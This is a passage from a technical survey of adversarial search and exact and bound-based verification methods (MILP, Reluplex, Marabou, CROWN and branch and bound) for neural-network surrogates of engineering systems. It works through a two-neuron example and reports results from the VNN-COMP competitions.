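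When the attack could change only one input, the surrogates with the lowest d_eff were the easiest to attack. This pattern did not hold when the attack could change more inputs. POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, so changing nine others adds little. It also builds each output field from 32 fixed patterns, which Roy and colleagues credit with limiting the damage. S-DeepONet has no such limit. It reads the heat-flux values in order and the last few have the most influence, so the attacks concentrated on those. Roy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on both how concentrated the sensitivity is and how large it is. That is plausible, but they tested only four surrogates of one heat exchanger, which is little evidence for a general rule.

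They also compared differential evolution with PGD. With three inputs on S-DeepONet, differential evolution succeeded in 94% of cases and PGD in 6%. With ten inputs on NOMAD, PGD did better, succeeding in 82% of cases compared with 66% for differential evolution.

### How far the inputs moved

Roy and colleagues limit the search to values between −1 and 1 in standardised units, where 0 is an input's average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The limit applies to the input's new value, not to the size of the change, so an attack can set the inlet temperature anywhere from 275.4 to 309.4 K, whatever it was before. An attack can therefore raise the temperature by up to 46 K from 263 K, the bottom of the operating range, but must lower it by at least 10 K from 320 K.

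The search therefore covers a fixed region in the middle of the operating range, not a perturbation box around each operating point. The effect is strongest for the heat flux. Every heat flux profile in the training data is half of a sine wave, close to zero at both ends of the channel, but the smallest value an attack can insert is 6,285 W/m². The attacks on S-DeepONet mostly changed values at one end, by about two standardised units. Each inserted value is normal for some position along the wall, but no training profile has a spike at the end of the channel. The results are therefore much more informative about a sensor that fails badly than about noise of one or two per cent.

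### Drift reported as error

The attack maximises

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

which compares the surrogate's new prediction with its old one. This is relative drift, and the correct flow at the perturbed input does not appear in it. Roy and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as error rising from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The 1.5% is a distance from the simulation, so the two figures measure different things.

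Some of the drift must be correct behaviour. Lowering the inlet velocity from 4.8 to 4.25 m/s slows the real flow by roughly 11%, so even an exact surrogate would probably fail a 10% threshold. At that threshold, changing one input succeeded in every case for three of the surrogates and in 87% of cases for NOMAD, but these success rates are a poor measure of the surrogates' error.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), a follow-up on defences, argues instead that the true output barely changes under such perturbations because the flow equations are well-posed. But well-posedness only guarantees that the solution varies continuously with the input, so a 46 K jump could still have a large effect. A theorem in Roy and colleagues' own paper also counts against this claim. It shows that as a surrogate's outputs and slopes approach those of the true system, its drift under attack approaches the true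 system's sensitivity. They read this as proof that accuracy makes surrogates vulnerable, but by the same measure the exact simulation would be vulnerable too.

The differences between the surrogates still suggest that much of the drift is error. If changing three inputs altered the flow by more than 30% in most cases, accurate surrogates would all show it. The search found changes that large in 94.5% of cases for S-DeepONet and in at most 25.2% for the other three. Either S-DeepONet's output changes too much at many of the perturbed inputs, or the others' outputs change too little. Running the simulation at those inputs would show which is true. Sun goes further and calls the solver during the attack.

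### What a hit or a miss establishes

A hit is conclusive for the property that the search tested, provided the input lies inside the permitted region. Roy and colleagues' hits prove that the surrogates' outputs can change by more than 30% when a few inputs take new values within one standard deviation of the average, but not that the true error is 30%. The deviation at a hit is also a lower bound on the worst-case deviation in the region.

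Even a thorough search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. In the heat-exchanger results at a 20% threshold, differential evolution succeeded on POD-DeepONet in 73.6% of cases when it could change up to three inputs, but in only 71.9% when it could change up to five. Any change to three inputs is also allowed when the limit is five, so the second search must have missed counterexamples in about five of the 310 cases.

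Some programs report a failed search as if it were a proof. SobolBox, another entrant in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, samples the box, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and returns "unsat" if none of them violates the requirement. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. For the competition's power-grid networks, the proposers adjusted the perturbations and thresholds until a simple PGD attack found nothing, so another failure of the same attack would add no information about those networks.

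For the two-neuron network, PGD shows that the lowest output in the square is at most 0.6, and the slope calculation showed that it is at least 0.3. Further searching could reduce the upper bound if a worse input exists, but raising the lower bound requires a proof.

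## Exact search with mixed-integer and SMT solvers

An exact solver can close the gap that the searches left. It treats the network's formulas as constraints and the inputs as unknowns, and runs until it finds the true worst case or proves that no input breaks the limit. The solver can use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. It can also use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together.

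### Writing a neuron as constraints

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, the sum that goes into the ReLU, and let h = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose z stays between l and u throughout the perturbation box. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. In the remaining case the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. The encoding then needs a binary variable a, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use four inequalities:

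h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore represent the ReLU exactly, with each value of a selecting one of its two linear pieces.

Engineers call this a big-M encoding, after the single large constant M that can replace both u and −l. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues use the single-constant form in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*. The constant must be large enough to avoid excluding valid inputs. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's pre-activation reaches 0.3. If u were mistakenly set to 0.1, the constraints would exclude, without warning, every input that gives a pre-activation above 0.1. The solver would then report a minimum of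 0.8 and appear to prove a requirement that is false.

If M is too large, the answer is still correct but the search is slower. MILP solvers usually start by letting the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear problem that they can solve quickly. Its solution is a lower bound on the true minimum. For the two-neuron network, this bound is 0.55 with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, but falls to −0.2 with M = 1 and to −9.2 with M = 10. The looser the bound, the more cases the solver has to examine before it can rule any out.

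Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier with 4,804 neurons. With separate bounds l and u for each neuron, a test took 3.5 seconds on average. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing bounds, but the number of cases explored also rose, from about 2 to 1,279. They also tried computing the bounds for the classifier's whole input range instead of the box around each image. Tests then took 58 seconds, not counting an hour spent once on computing the bounds. Verification around an operating point benefits because a small box gives tight bounds.

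### The two-neuron network, solved

Both pre-activations range from −0.1 to 0.3 in the square, so both neurons are unstable. The complete problem is to minimise y subject to

0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6

z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.9 and z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.1

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 0.3 a1, h1 ≤ z1 + 0.1 (1 − a1)

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 0.3 a2, h2 ≤ z2 + 0.1 (1 − a2)

y = 1 + 3 h1 − 2 h2, with a1 and a2 each 0 or 1.

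Fixing a1 and a2 leaves a linear problem, whose lowest and highest values lie at corners of the region where that on/off pattern occurs.

| Neurons on | y in this region | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + 5 x2 − 1.9 | 0.6 at (0.5, 0.4) | 1.7 at (0.6, 0.6) |
| first only | 3 x1 + 3 x2 − 1.7 | 1.0 at (0.4, 0.5) | 1.6 at (0.5, 0.6) |
| second only | 0.8 − 2 x1 + 2 x2 | 0.6 at (0.5, 0.4) | 1.0 at (0.4, 0.5) |
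| neither | 1 | 1.0 at (0.4, 0.5) | 1.0 at (0.4, 0.5) |

The exact minimum is 0.6, so the counterexample that PGD found is the input with the lowest output in the square. It lies in the middle of the lower edge, where the first neuron switches. The exact maximum is 1.7, so the largest deviation from the nominal 1.1 is 0.6 upward.

A solver can often skip some of the cases. To prove that y never falls below 0.6, it is enough to split on the second neuron. If that neuron is off, y = 1 + 3 h1, which is at least 1. If it is on, h2 = z2. Since h1 is at least z1 and also at least 0, 3 h1 is at least 2 z1, and therefore

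y ≥ 1 + 2 z1 − 2 z2 = 4 x2 − 1 ≥ 0.6.

The state of the first neuron doesn't matter in either case.

### Three queries

Both forms of the verification question can use the same constraints. For the decision form, a feasibility query adds the constraint y < 0.65, and the solver can stop at the first input that satisfies it, which may be only a mild violation. An optimisation query takes more work because the solver has to prove that no allowed input produces a worse deviation than the one it reports.

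A third query asks for the smallest perturbation that causes a violation. The size of the box, r, becomes a variable, and the solver minimises r subject to

|x1 − 0.5| ≤ r, |x2 − 0.5| ≤ r and y ≤ 0.65.

For the two-neuron network, the answer is r = 0.0875, at (0.4875, 0.4125). The output there is exactly 0.65, and any larger box contains a violation. An engineer could use this figure to specify how accurate the two sensors must be. However, the bounds l and u must hold for the largest r considered, so they may be looser than in a query with a fixed small box.

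A solver that returns only yes or no can find the same radius by bisection, as Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Incorrect by Construction*. For the two-neuron network, starting from an interval of 0 to 0.1, the requirement holds at radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, where the lowest outputs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. It fails at 0.09375, where the lowest output is 0.625. Ten queries locate the radius to within 0.0001.

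In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) ran smallest-perturbation queries on networks that label a power grid's operating points safe or unsafe. For a network with 150 hidden neurons, the queries took 5.5 seconds on average. After they set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network, the average query time fell to 0.3 seconds, while test accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis note that the method extends to regression, for example to a network that predicts how strongly a grid damps its oscillations. A solver could then find the lowest and highest damping the network predicts in a region. Bounding the error between predicted and actual damping also requires constraints that describe the grid.

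### Requirements on many outputs

The Airbus rule sets an upper and a lower limit on each of 81 stresses, so a surrogate can break it in 162 ways. A MILP can cover them all with one binary variable b per limit:

deviation_j ≥ tolerance_j − M_j (1 − b_j) for each limit j

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_162 ≥ 1

Setting b_j to 1 forces the deviation to reach limit j, and setting it to 0 removes that requirement. The last line requires at least one b_j to be 1. If bounds prove that some outputs stay within tolerance, the engineer can drop their limits.

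The alternative is to run 162 separate queries. Each is simpler, and together they give the worst case for every stress, whereas the joint query may stop at the first violation. For the largest deviation over all outputs, Tjeng and colleagues give a similar encoding of a maximum, which uses one binary variable for each value that could be the largest.

A failure that requires several outputs to go wrong together can be encoded without extra binary variables. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, studied a network that sets a car's throttle, steering and brake. One dangerous combination was a throttle of at least 0.9, steering of −0.75 or less and almost no braking. The study used the solver Marabou and found that none of six such combinations occurred in three recorded situations. However, it tested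 only individual readings, first clean and then randomly disturbed, and left ranges of inputs to future work. Running the network gives the same answer for a single reading, so a solver is useful only when the inputs can vary over a box.

### Reluplex and Marabou

An SMT solver can represent a ReLU directly as the logical rule that h = z if z is positive and h = 0 otherwise. A general-purpose solver tries both cases for neuron after neuron, which quickly becomes unmanageable. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays these case splits for as long as possible.

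Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value. While some variable lies outside its bounds, simplex adjusts it and changes others to keep all the equations true. If no such change is possible, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex follows the same procedure but treats each ReLU's input z and output h as separate variables that may temporarily violate h = max(0, z).

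Here is a condensed run on the two-neuron network, looking for an input with y ≤ 0.64 and starting from the operating point.

1. At (0.5, 0.5), y is 1.1, which is too high. Simplex lowers h1 from 0.1 to 0 and raises h2 from 0.1 to 0.18, so that y = 0.64. Both ReLUs are now broken, because z1 and z2 are still 0.1.
2. To repair the first ReLU, the solver lowers z1 to 0, for example by moving the inputs to (0.45, 0.45).
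3. To repair the second, it raises z2 to 0.18 while keeping x1 + x2 at 0.9. This gives (0.49, 0.41), which lies in the square.

All the constraints now hold, so the solver returns "sat" without splitting any cases. In other problems, repairing one ReLU keeps breaking another. Katz and colleagues therefore split on a neuron after repairing it five times, solving once with it on and once with it off. Each assumption tightens the bounds on other variables, which can determine whether more neurons are on or off without splitting on them. They found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

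The test case for Reluplex was a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 45 networks of five inputs and 300 neurons each. The networks output a score for each manoeuvre, and some of the properties were limits on a single score, as in regression. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and timed out on the other four.

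On eight easier threshold queries, each with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers tested solved more than two. All eight queries had a satisfying input, so the comparison gives little evidence about how well the solvers prove that no such input exists. The comparison also depended on how the researchers encoded the networks for Gurobi. Later the same year, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their tighter MILP encoding was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbations for digit classifiers.

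Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default method. The solver now sums the amounts by which the ReLU constraints are violated and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, it chooses the neuron with the most influence on that total, and it recomputes the bounds after every split. Users can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP through Marabou, because each solver does well on problems that are hard for the other.

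Marabou can also write a certificate for an "unsat" answer, which otherwise comes with nothing to check. The certificate is a tree of case splits. Each branch ends in a combination of linear constraints that contradicts the bounds, much like the inequality y ≥ 4 x2 − 1 above. A separate checker can confirm the arithmetic, which is useful because rounding errors can cause a solver to give a wrong answer. When Wu and colleagues wrote their paper, certificates did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

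### Activations other than ReLU

The same scheme works for any piecewise-linear activation. HardTanh, for example, equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that interval. It has three linear pieces, while ReLU has two, so it needs more case distinctions, but the encoding is still exact.

Curved activations such as tanh and the sigmoid have no exact linear encoding. For these, Marabou bounds the curve with straight lines and solves the resulting easier problem. If the easier problem has no solution, the property holds. If the solver returns a candidate that does not lie on the curve, Marabou adds lines that exclude it and solves again.

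Between z = 0 and z = 1, the straight line joining the endpoints of tanh lies below the curve. At z = 0.5, the line passes through 0.381, while tanh is 0.462. The solver might propose h = 0.40 at that point. Two shorter lines that meet at (0.5, 0.462) exclude this value and follow the curve more closely elsewhere. Pulina and Tacchella's program refined its approximations in a similar way in 2010. Refinement may take a very long time if the true worst case is extremely close to the limit.

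### What the hardness result implies

Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a method that always found violations quickly would also solve a huge class of notoriously hard problems. Katz and colleagues proved this with logic puzzles in which every clause, such as "A or B or not C", must be true. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and a small piece of network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

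where q1, q2 and q3 are the truth values of a clause's three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. With n clauses, the sum of these values reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore be a fast puzzle solver.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard to decide whether a single output stays below a threshold, which is the basic regression question. That result holds for a box of any size, so shrinking the box does not remove the worst-case hardness.

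In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved, under a standard assumption, that small random changes to the weights do not make every network easy to verify. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on unlikely coincidences among the weights. The paper does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

All these results describe how the worst-case effort grows with network size. They don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange point out that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, because a solver can try every on/off pattern and solve a linear problem for each. A 32-neuron fuel sensor still has 4.3 billion patterns, but real solvers try far fewer. Wong and colleagues found the exact worst case for each of 1,000 test examples in 15–20 minutes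 total, or about one second per example.

Exact search is also easier when the network has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary in the input space. With 32 neurons, these boundaries create at most 529 regions for two inputs and 242,825 for five. For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the number of regions at roughly n^(dL), where n is the number of neurons per layer, d the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. They also proved, again under a standard assumption, that no method is fundamentally faster in the worst case than checking the regions one by one. The advantage of having few inputs therefore disappears quickly as inputs or layers are added.

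The number of unstable neurons predicts solving time better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues recorded both for five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Neurons in total | Unstable neurons, average | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |

The two networks with 4,804 neurons differ only in how they were trained, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The 500-neuron network does not fit the pattern. Tjeng and colleagues found that time also depends on how many labels the solver can rule out in advance, and it could rule out none for that network. A regression query has no labels, so the pattern might hold more closely there, but this cannot be confirmed from these figures.

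### Stopping early

A MILP solver that runs out of time while minimising y still returns the best input it has found and a lower bound on y that covers every case it has not ruled out. The true minimum lies between that bound and the value of y at that input. Suppose a gradient search has supplied the point (0.5, 0.4), where y = 0.6, and the solver stops before its first split with a lower bound of 0.55. The point disproves a requirement of y ≥ 0.65, and the bound proves a requirement of y ≥ 0.5, but a requirement of y ≥ 0.58 remains open.

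Like a failed attack, a best value that meets the requirement does not by itself prove that no input violates it. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore solve to a zero optimality gap, where the best value equals the lower bound. The gap does not always have to close, because a lower bound that reaches the limit is enough for a proof.

In a smallest-perturbation query, the lower bound is itself a guarantee, because no violation can lie closer to the operating point than that distance.

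The remaining gap can be large or negligible. For the 500-neuron classifier, Tjeng and colleagues established only that between 14.36% and 30.81% of the test images had a misclassified point in their box. For a network with 107,496 neurons, the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

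## Output bounds and branch and bound

A verifier often doesn't need the exact minimum, because a lower bound that reaches the limit is enough for a proof. Bound propagation computes such a bound by passing bounds through the network layer by layer, which takes much less computation than an exact solution but can give a loose result. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to settle each one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in the field's annual competition have converged on this combination, run on graphics processors.

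### Interval arithmetic

The simplest version tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. In the two-neuron network, z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.9 is lowest when both inputs are 0.4 and highest when both are 0.6, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The other pre-activation, z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.1, has the same range. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 0.3. Since y = 1 + 3 h1 − 2 h2, the lowest value these intervals allow is

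1 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.40,

and the highest is 1.9. The true range is 0.6 to 1.7.

The lower bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. The second neuron outputs 0.3 only at (0.6, 0.4), where the first outputs 0.1, not 0. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network, the slack from each layer also widens the next layer's intervals.

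### Linear relaxation

CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly keep track of the inputs by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If an unstable neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, its output h satisfies

α z ≤ h ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the neuron's input range, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN usually sets α to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Both neurons here range from −0.1 to 0.3, so α = 1. A stable neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.

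The sign of a neuron's weight determines which line to use. For a lower bound on y, h1 has a positive weight and needs its lower line, h1 ≥ z1. The weight of h2 is negative, so it needs its upper line, h2 ≤ 0.75 z2 + 0.075. Substituting both gives

y ≥ 1 + 3 z1 − 2 (0.75 z2 + 0.075) = 1.5 x1 + 4.5 x2 − 2.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is lowest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.40. In a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution from the output back to the inputs. It also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it computes the same way, starting from the first layer.

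The extra work does not improve the lower bound. For the upper bound, the same method gives y ≤ 0.25 x1 + 4.25 x2 − 1, which is at most 1.7. This is the exact maximum, whereas intervals gave 1.9. A single pass therefore proves that the output never rises more than 0.6 above its nominal value of 1.1.

### Optimised slopes

α-CROWN treats the slope as something to tune. Leaving α open for the first neuron gives

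y ≥ (3α − 1.5) x1 + (3α + 1.5) x2 + 0.7 − 2.7α.

With α = 0, the bound's lowest value is 0.40, at (0.6, 0.4). With α = 1, it is also 0.40, at the opposite end of the lower edge. With α = 0.5, x1 drops out and the bound becomes 3 x2 − 0.65, which is never below 0.55. The program finds good slopes by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

Tuning the slopes takes many passes, which makes it slower than using fixed ones. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) use fixed slopes when the bounds serve as a training penalty and tuned slopes to verify the finished network.

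No slope raises the bound above 0.55, which is also a MILP solver's bound before its first split. At (0.5, 0.4), the upper line allows h2 to be 0.225, although h2 is actually 0.2 there. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe this limit on methods that approximate one neuron at a time as the "convex relaxation barrier".

Bounding several neurons jointly can get past the barrier. Throughout the square, h2 − 1.5 h1 is at most 0.2, which is enough to imply y ≥ 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.60. But finding joint bounds takes a lot of computation, and in this tiny network finding this one is as hard as solving the original problem. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute joint bounds only for a few neurons that look likely to help. In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, their addition to Marabou solved 49% more queries than the basic version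 and reduced running time by 17%. The method reduces every query to whether one number can exceed zero, so it applies directly to a limit on a regression output, but the gain there could be larger or smaller.

### Splitting on unstable neurons

β-CROWN adds case splits. Splitting on the second neuron of the small network gives the same two cases as the exact solver's proof: y is at least 1 when the neuron is off, and at least 4 x2 − 1, or 0.60, when it is on. The bound for the whole square is therefore 0.60, the exact minimum. The second case needs a retuned slope of 2/3 for the first neuron, because a slope of 1 would have given only 0.50.

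Splitting on the first neuron instead would not have improved the bound. If that neuron is on, h1 = z1 and the bound is again 1.5 x1 + 4.5 x2 − 2, with its lowest value of 0.40 at (0.4, 0.4). But z1 is negative at that corner, so the corner lies outside this case. β-CROWN accounts for this by subtracting β z1, where β is a tunable nonnegative number. Because z1 is never negative when the neuron is on, the subtraction never raises the expression within this case, so the bound remains valid, but it does raise the expression at the excluded corner. With β = 1.5 the bound becomes 3 x2 − 0.65, which is at least 0.55, no better than before the split.

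The full procedure for proving a limit is as follows.

1. Bound the output over the whole box, and stop if the bound reaches the limit.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create one subproblem with it on and one with it off.
3. Bound both subproblems and discard any whose bound reaches the limit.
4. Repeat with the remaining subproblems until none are left or a counterexample turns up.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because fixing the state of every neuron leaves a linear problem. The number of subproblems can double at each level of splitting, so the method depends on discarding most of them early. A graphics processor helps by bounding many subproblems at once. The 2025 version of the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation. Its developers report that this reduced problem size and running time by more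 than half on problems about the stability of controllers.

A tool can also split the inputs. Cutting the square at x1 = 0.5 happens to work very well. In the left half, h2 is at most 0.2, so plain intervals give y ≥ 0.60. In the right half, neither neuron changes state, so y = x1 + 5 x2 − 1.9 exactly, which is also at least 0.60. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Curved functions have no natural switching point, so an extension called GenBaB chooses where to split them. Giraud and colleagues use GenBaB for the quadratic equations of power flow.

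### When a bound misses the limit

The table shows what each method can establish about three possible requirements for the small network.

| Method | Lower bound | y ≥ 0.50 | y ≥ 0.58 | y ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.40 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 0.40 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0.5 | 0.55 | proved | unknown | unknown |
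| One split on the second neuron | 0.60 | proved | proved | unknown |

The requirement of 0.58 holds, but only the last method proves it. The bound of 0.55 is below the requirement, but this does not mean that some input violates it. The requirement of 0.65 is false, and showing this takes an actual input that violates it, because no lower bound can do so, however tight it is.

Tools look for that input in the subproblems they have not yet discarded. A natural candidate is the point where the lower bound is smallest. After the split, 4 x2 − 1 equals 0.60 all along the lower edge of the square, so a tool might try the corner (0.6, 0.4). The network outputs 0.7 there, which is acceptable. A gradient search from that corner moves left along the edge in steps of 0.025. Its third step reaches (0.525, 0.4), where y = 0.625 violates the requirement.

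If every such search fails, further splitting will still find a counterexample, because the linear case with both neurons on has its minimum at a real one, (0.5, 0.4). NNV's exact mode can compute the full set of counterexamples, which for this requirement is the thin triangle on the lower edge.

### From yes or no to a worst-case value

α,β-CROWN checks a stated limit and does not report the worst deviation. Giraud and colleagues obtain one by binary search, which they use to measure how badly power-grid surrogates can break operating limits. The search keeps a lower limit L and an upper limit U on the worst case and repeatedly asks the verifier about the midpoint:

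- If the verifier proves that the deviation never exceeds the midpoint, U moves down to it.
- If it returns a counterexample, L moves up to the deviation at that input.
- If it runs out of time, L moves up to the midpoint.

The search ends when U − L is small enough or the total time runs out, and it returns U.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the largest fall below the nominal output of 1.1 in the small network. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.40 on the output, so the fall is at most 0.70, which is the first value of U. In this example, the verifier tunes slopes but cannot split, and its gradient search finds the point (0.5, 0.4).

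| Is the fall always at most … | Answer | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | no, it is 0.50 at (0.5, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.525 | no answer | 0.525 | 0.55 |

The true worst fall is 0.50, which lies outside the final interval. When the query timed out, the search raised L to 0.525 only to try a looser limit, which is easier to prove. It had not shown that a fall of 0.525 can happen. U is still correct because the search changes it only after a proof. Once a query has timed out, a small final gap between L and U is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

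The initial U has to be a proven bound, because the search returns it unchanged if every query times out. It also helps to record the largest deviation at an actual counterexample separately from L. In the example, that gives a reliable range of 0.50 to 0.55.

### Regression and control in the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no answers marked wrong.

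Most of the problems involve classifiers, but several sets involve numerical predictions or controllers. The table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, the baseline that runs a gradient attack and then tries fixed and tuned slopes without splitting.

| Problem set | What the problems concern | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Violated, by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
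| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft component | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | database lookups and video bitrates | 194 | 194 | 0 | 26 |
| ml4acopf | settings for a power grid | 69 | 62 | 6 | 17 |
| LinearizeNN | steering of a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 59 | 1 | 15 |
| cGAN | distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 21 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| LSNC | stability of a quadrotor's controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
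| Cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

α,β-CROWN left only two of these 498 problems unsolved. SuperSimple solved 64, which suggests that bounds without splitting rarely suffice for such tasks. The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, however, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has other refinements, including a MILP solver for small networks.

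Other tools' results varied widely. Seven solved every Collins problem, but on the quadrotor set only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, and the next best tool solved nine. Progress since the first exact solvers is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks, where Reluplex took about 110 hours on a single property. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in a set that includes that property, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The hardware was also very different, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

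The high success rate does not mean that regression networks are easy to verify in general, because few inputs vary in these problems. The Collins networks take 400 to 800 input values, but only 2 to 16 vary in the perturbation tests, by 5% to 40%. The taxiing, image and quadrotor problems have at most six inputs. A surrogate like the one at Airbus, with 216 loads that all vary at once, could be considerably harder to verify.

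The proposers had adjusted the power-grid problems to withstand a simple gradient attack. SuperSimple's attack found no violations in them, but three other tools found six each.

The competition's older file format also limited regression specifications, which could not relate an output to the inputs or use trigonometric functions. The taxiing problems therefore used networks with added connections that copied the inputs to the output, and the power-grid problems built the grid's equations into the network. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. This makes it easier to ask whether a surrogate stays close to a formula for the correct answer, or to another network, at every input in the box.

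### Checking the tools' answers

In 2025, some counterexamples broke the limit on one machine and not on another because of rounding, so running a counterexample through the network was not always a conclusive check. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. In one set of 50 problems, all of which contained hidden counterexamples, CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, had declared 18 proved. It earned 180 points for those answers under exact scoring and lost 2,700 with the tolerance.

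Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original requirement while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the limit, the counterexample overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but another tool's proof is still accepted.

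This compromise probably explains why at least one of the 50 adaptive cruise control problems earned points for both a proof and a counterexample. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51. A margin of 0.0001 is negligible for a temperature in kelvin but could be significant for a normalised output with a very tight tolerance.

Claimed proofs receive much less scrutiny. A tool loses points for a wrong one only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025, SobolBox came second on the power-grid problems, mostly because of 54 "unsat" answers that it had inferred from samples, and it received no penalty. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to supply a proof with each "unsat" answer.

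## Two industrial tests around recorded operating points

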